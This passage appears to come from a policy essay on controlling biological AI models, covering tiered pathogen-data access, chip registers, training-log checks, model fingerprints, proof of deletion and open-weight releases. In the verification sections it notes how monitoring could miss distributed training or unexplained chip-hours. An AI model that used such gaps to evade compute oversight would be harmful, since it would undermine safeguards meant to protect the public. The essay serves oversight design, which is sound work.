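At the two highest levels, researchers would analyse the data on a secure server, called a "trusted research environment", and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, researchers also could not export the weights of any model trained on the server, because the weights would carry what the model had learned from the data.

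At the lower levels, where users could download files, the hidden marks might help trace leaks. If 12 approved laboratories each received a slightly different version of a dataset, a copy found online could point to one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such marks don't reliably survive editing, and that future methods must also make it hard to plant a mark to frame someone else.

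The rules would cover only newly created data. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review their decision within a guaranteed time. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded researchers. American DNA screening policy is still not that broad. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body, a safeguard meant to avoid the problems with committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to decide and are hard to challenge.

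There is some evidence that withholding data works. Developers left certain virus data out of the training of Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3, and both models did worse on tests involving those viruses. When researchers, including some who wrote the proposal, trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, its predictions improved. This suggests that leaving data out of an open model achieves little if others can obtain the data and add it later. That strengthens the case for controlling the data itself, but it also shows a weakness in the proposal, whose rules would not cover the many virus sequences that are already public.

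Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. In August 2026, a RAND report recommended nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including protecting biological tools and datasets (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)).

One scientific objection is that a model may learn something about one organism from data on another, because all living things share ancestors. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that restricting virus data would achieve little if a model could acquire the same abilities from data on distantly related organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision in that case. They mention that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements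 that the higher levels are meant to protect. More experiments like those with Evo 2 could settle how much models can learn about one organism from data on others, and it would be sensible to run them before writing the levels into law.

Another objection is that the scheme could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how it would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, before anyone could be sure how significant the outbreak was. The genome would have been BDL-1 because it was a plain virus sequence, so users would have had to register but not wait for approval, and the delay might have been short. Vaccine makers also needed quick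 access to measurements of how new variants escaped immunity, which would have been at a much higher level. The exemption would therefore have to take effect within days, perhaps automatically when a government reports an unusual outbreak.

Restrictions may also become easier to get around. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, warns that advanced AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software. Any country that published the kind of data that others restrict would also weaken everyone else's controls, so Bloomfield and colleagues think the scheme can work in the long run only if all nations with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

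### Declared chips and logs of training

Researchers who study how to verify agreements on AI have concentrated on the chips that train large models. Chips are much easier to count than files because few factories can make the most advanced ones and a chip can't be copied the way a file can. A register could record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' sales.

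*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with them. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms in declared data centres. To find undeclared centres, they could study satellite images, including infrared ones, and the records of companies that supply specialised parts. Inspectors can use these supplier records to test whether a declaration is complete, much as UN inspectors used Iraq's growth medium imports.

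Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding computers that are too weak for a large training run, then checking that the rest are not doing one. It targets large runs because nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well enough to write a workable ban on dangerous systems themselves.

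In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one possible check based on logs. As a model trains, the chips would occasionally record a short code that depends on the model's current weights. The developer would keep a full account of the training, so that inspectors could later repeat a few sections of it and see whether they produced the recorded codes.

Inspectors could also use chip-hours to draw up something like a nuclear material balance. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs record 6.5 million chip-hours of declared work and 500,000 of idle time and repairs, 200,000 are unaccounted for.

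Unexplained use = 7.2 million − 6.5 million − 0.5 million = 200,000 chip-hours

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, those hours amount to about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. The gap is far too small to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would need almost 70 million chip-hours, nearly ten times the centre's monthly capacity. But the gap is nearly three times the biological threshold in the 2023 order, and ordinary mistakes in the logs could easily be that large, since it is less than 3 per cent of the centre's total.

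The verification methods suit the largest general-purpose models much better than biological ones. Excluding weak computers makes verification affordable, but would also exclude many of the machines on which scientists train biological tools. Training spread over many small sites is hard to verify even for large models. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices could together train a large model, checks that focus on specialised chips would miss it.

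Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. A state would want to know that a monitoring device on its chips didn't also reveal commercial or military secrets.

### Fingerprints and proof of deletion

The short codes in training logs are digital fingerprints, which software can calculate for any file. In a toy version, a model has three weights, 12, 7 and 30. The software multiplies each by its position, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 97:

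(1 × 12) + (2 × 7) + (3 × 30) = 116, which leaves 19

If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the sum becomes 118 and the fingerprint 21. Many other sets of weights would also give 19, but real fingerprints are so long and complex that nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

The institute could register its model's fingerprint with a regulator without revealing the weights, giving inspectors a baseline for later checks. If an inspector asked to test the registered model, the institute couldn't substitute a safer one undetected, because the substitute's fingerprint would not match.

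An exact copy of a model has the same fingerprint as the original, so a match proves that the inspected file is identical to the one on record but not that it is the only copy. A mismatch proves even less, because changing one weight out of 40 billion gives the model a new fingerprint without noticeably changing what it can do.

Inspectors could test whether a model has been deleted from a computer if they knew exactly how much data the computer can store. If it can store 100 gigabytes, they could disconnect it from all networks, fill it with 100 gigabytes of random numbers and check that they can retrieve all of them. Random numbers can't be compressed, so if one gigabyte of the model remained, the computer would have room for only 99 gigabytes of them and would fail the test. Crushing the drive in front of witnesses would be simpler but more expensive.

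Either method can prove that one device no longer holds the model, but inspectors would still have to take the developer's word that they had seen every device. A developer that kept its training data and code could also train a similar model again, much as a laboratory can regrow a culture from an undeclared vial. Deletion is most convincing when the model has always been kept on a few well-guarded machines with complete logs, and even then a gap in the logs could mean bad record-keeping or a missing copy. Iraq's unsupervised destruction of its weapons left inspectors with the same uncertainty.

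### When the weights are already public

Suppose the institute puts its model on a public website, and 5,000 people download it before a researcher discovers that it can do something dangerous. The institute's declarations about itself, its data and its training run would still be accurate, but they would not help officials find those copies or any that the downloaders had passed on.

A register of chips would show who could train another large model, but the institute's model could run on a few chips that no register covered. The training logs would record how the model was made, but not how others later changed it on their own computers. Its fingerprint would identify only unaltered copies. The institute could delete its own copy and prove it, but other copies would remain. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, gives the inability to undo a release and the lack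 of access control as reasons for particular care with open models.

Data restrictions might still have some effect if the model needed further training on restricted data to become dangerous, because people with a copy of the weights would lack that data. Companies would also still screen DNA orders. Registering the model could help too, because officials would know that it exists and could test it and warn those companies.

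Any other measure has to be taken before release. The NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to a tool's level of risk, and notes that managed access also allows oversight of how people use the tool. If the institute kept the weights on its own server and let approved scientists send queries, it would have a list of users and a record of their queries. It could also withdraw access when the researcher reported the problem. But honest scientists could no longer inspect or adapt the model freely, so this arrangement would be hard to justify for the great majority of biological tools.

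### Whether biology is a good model for AI

There are good reasons not to model AI rules on the Biological Weapons Convention. It has neither inspectors nor binding declarations, and few officials read its voluntary reports. For AI, chips can also support a system closer to nuclear accounting.

There are also differences beyond the treaty's history. A vial of bacteria is in one place, and using it requires a laboratory, equipment and skill, whereas copies of an AI model can be in thousands of places on the day of its release. The convention deals with states, but companies and universities build most AI models. It also bans a purpose that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no comparable agreement about which AI systems nobody should build. Finally, its members have not changed their reporting forms since 2011, and AI rules left unrevised for that long would cover technology no longer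 in use.

This argument is convincing for the largest AI models, because the chips can be counted and there are few developers. It is weaker for small biological models, because the nuclear approach to accounting fails for them as it does for pathogens. A small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a stockpile, and a single copy of a model can be duplicated. Both can be used to develop either a vaccine or a weapon, and inspectors can learn almost nothing from the amount held.

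Biologists and diplomats have worked on that problem for half a century, and some of their solutions also apply to AI models. American laboratories control working cultures by restricting who can handle them and in which rooms, rather than by counting cells. Developers could control unreleased model weights in a similar way, with a list of approved staff, a small number of machines and a log of every access. Developers and the cloud companies that host their models could also each record every transfer, as laboratories do with select agents.

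The general purpose criterion applies even to organisms that nobody has to report. AI rules that rely on computing thresholds need a similar provision, because a dangerous biological model may be far too small to reach the threshold. A law could use the threshold to decide who must report and still forbid anyone to develop a model of any size for use in a biological weapon.

Like the declaration triggers in the failed 2001 draft protocol, a rule for biological AI could combine several features, such as the type of training data and what the model can do in tests, instead of relying on computing power alone. The neglect of the annual reports suggests that a government should decide who will read developers' declarations and how they will use them before requiring any.

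The timing of a declaration matters more for AI models than for biological stocks. A laboratory that declares its stock a year late still has the stock, and inspectors can still visit the laboratory. New York allows a developer to publish its safety report at the same time as the model. That may be soon enough if the model is available only through the company's own interface, since the company can still withdraw it, but if the weights can be downloaded, a report published on the day of release comes too late for anyone to act on it.
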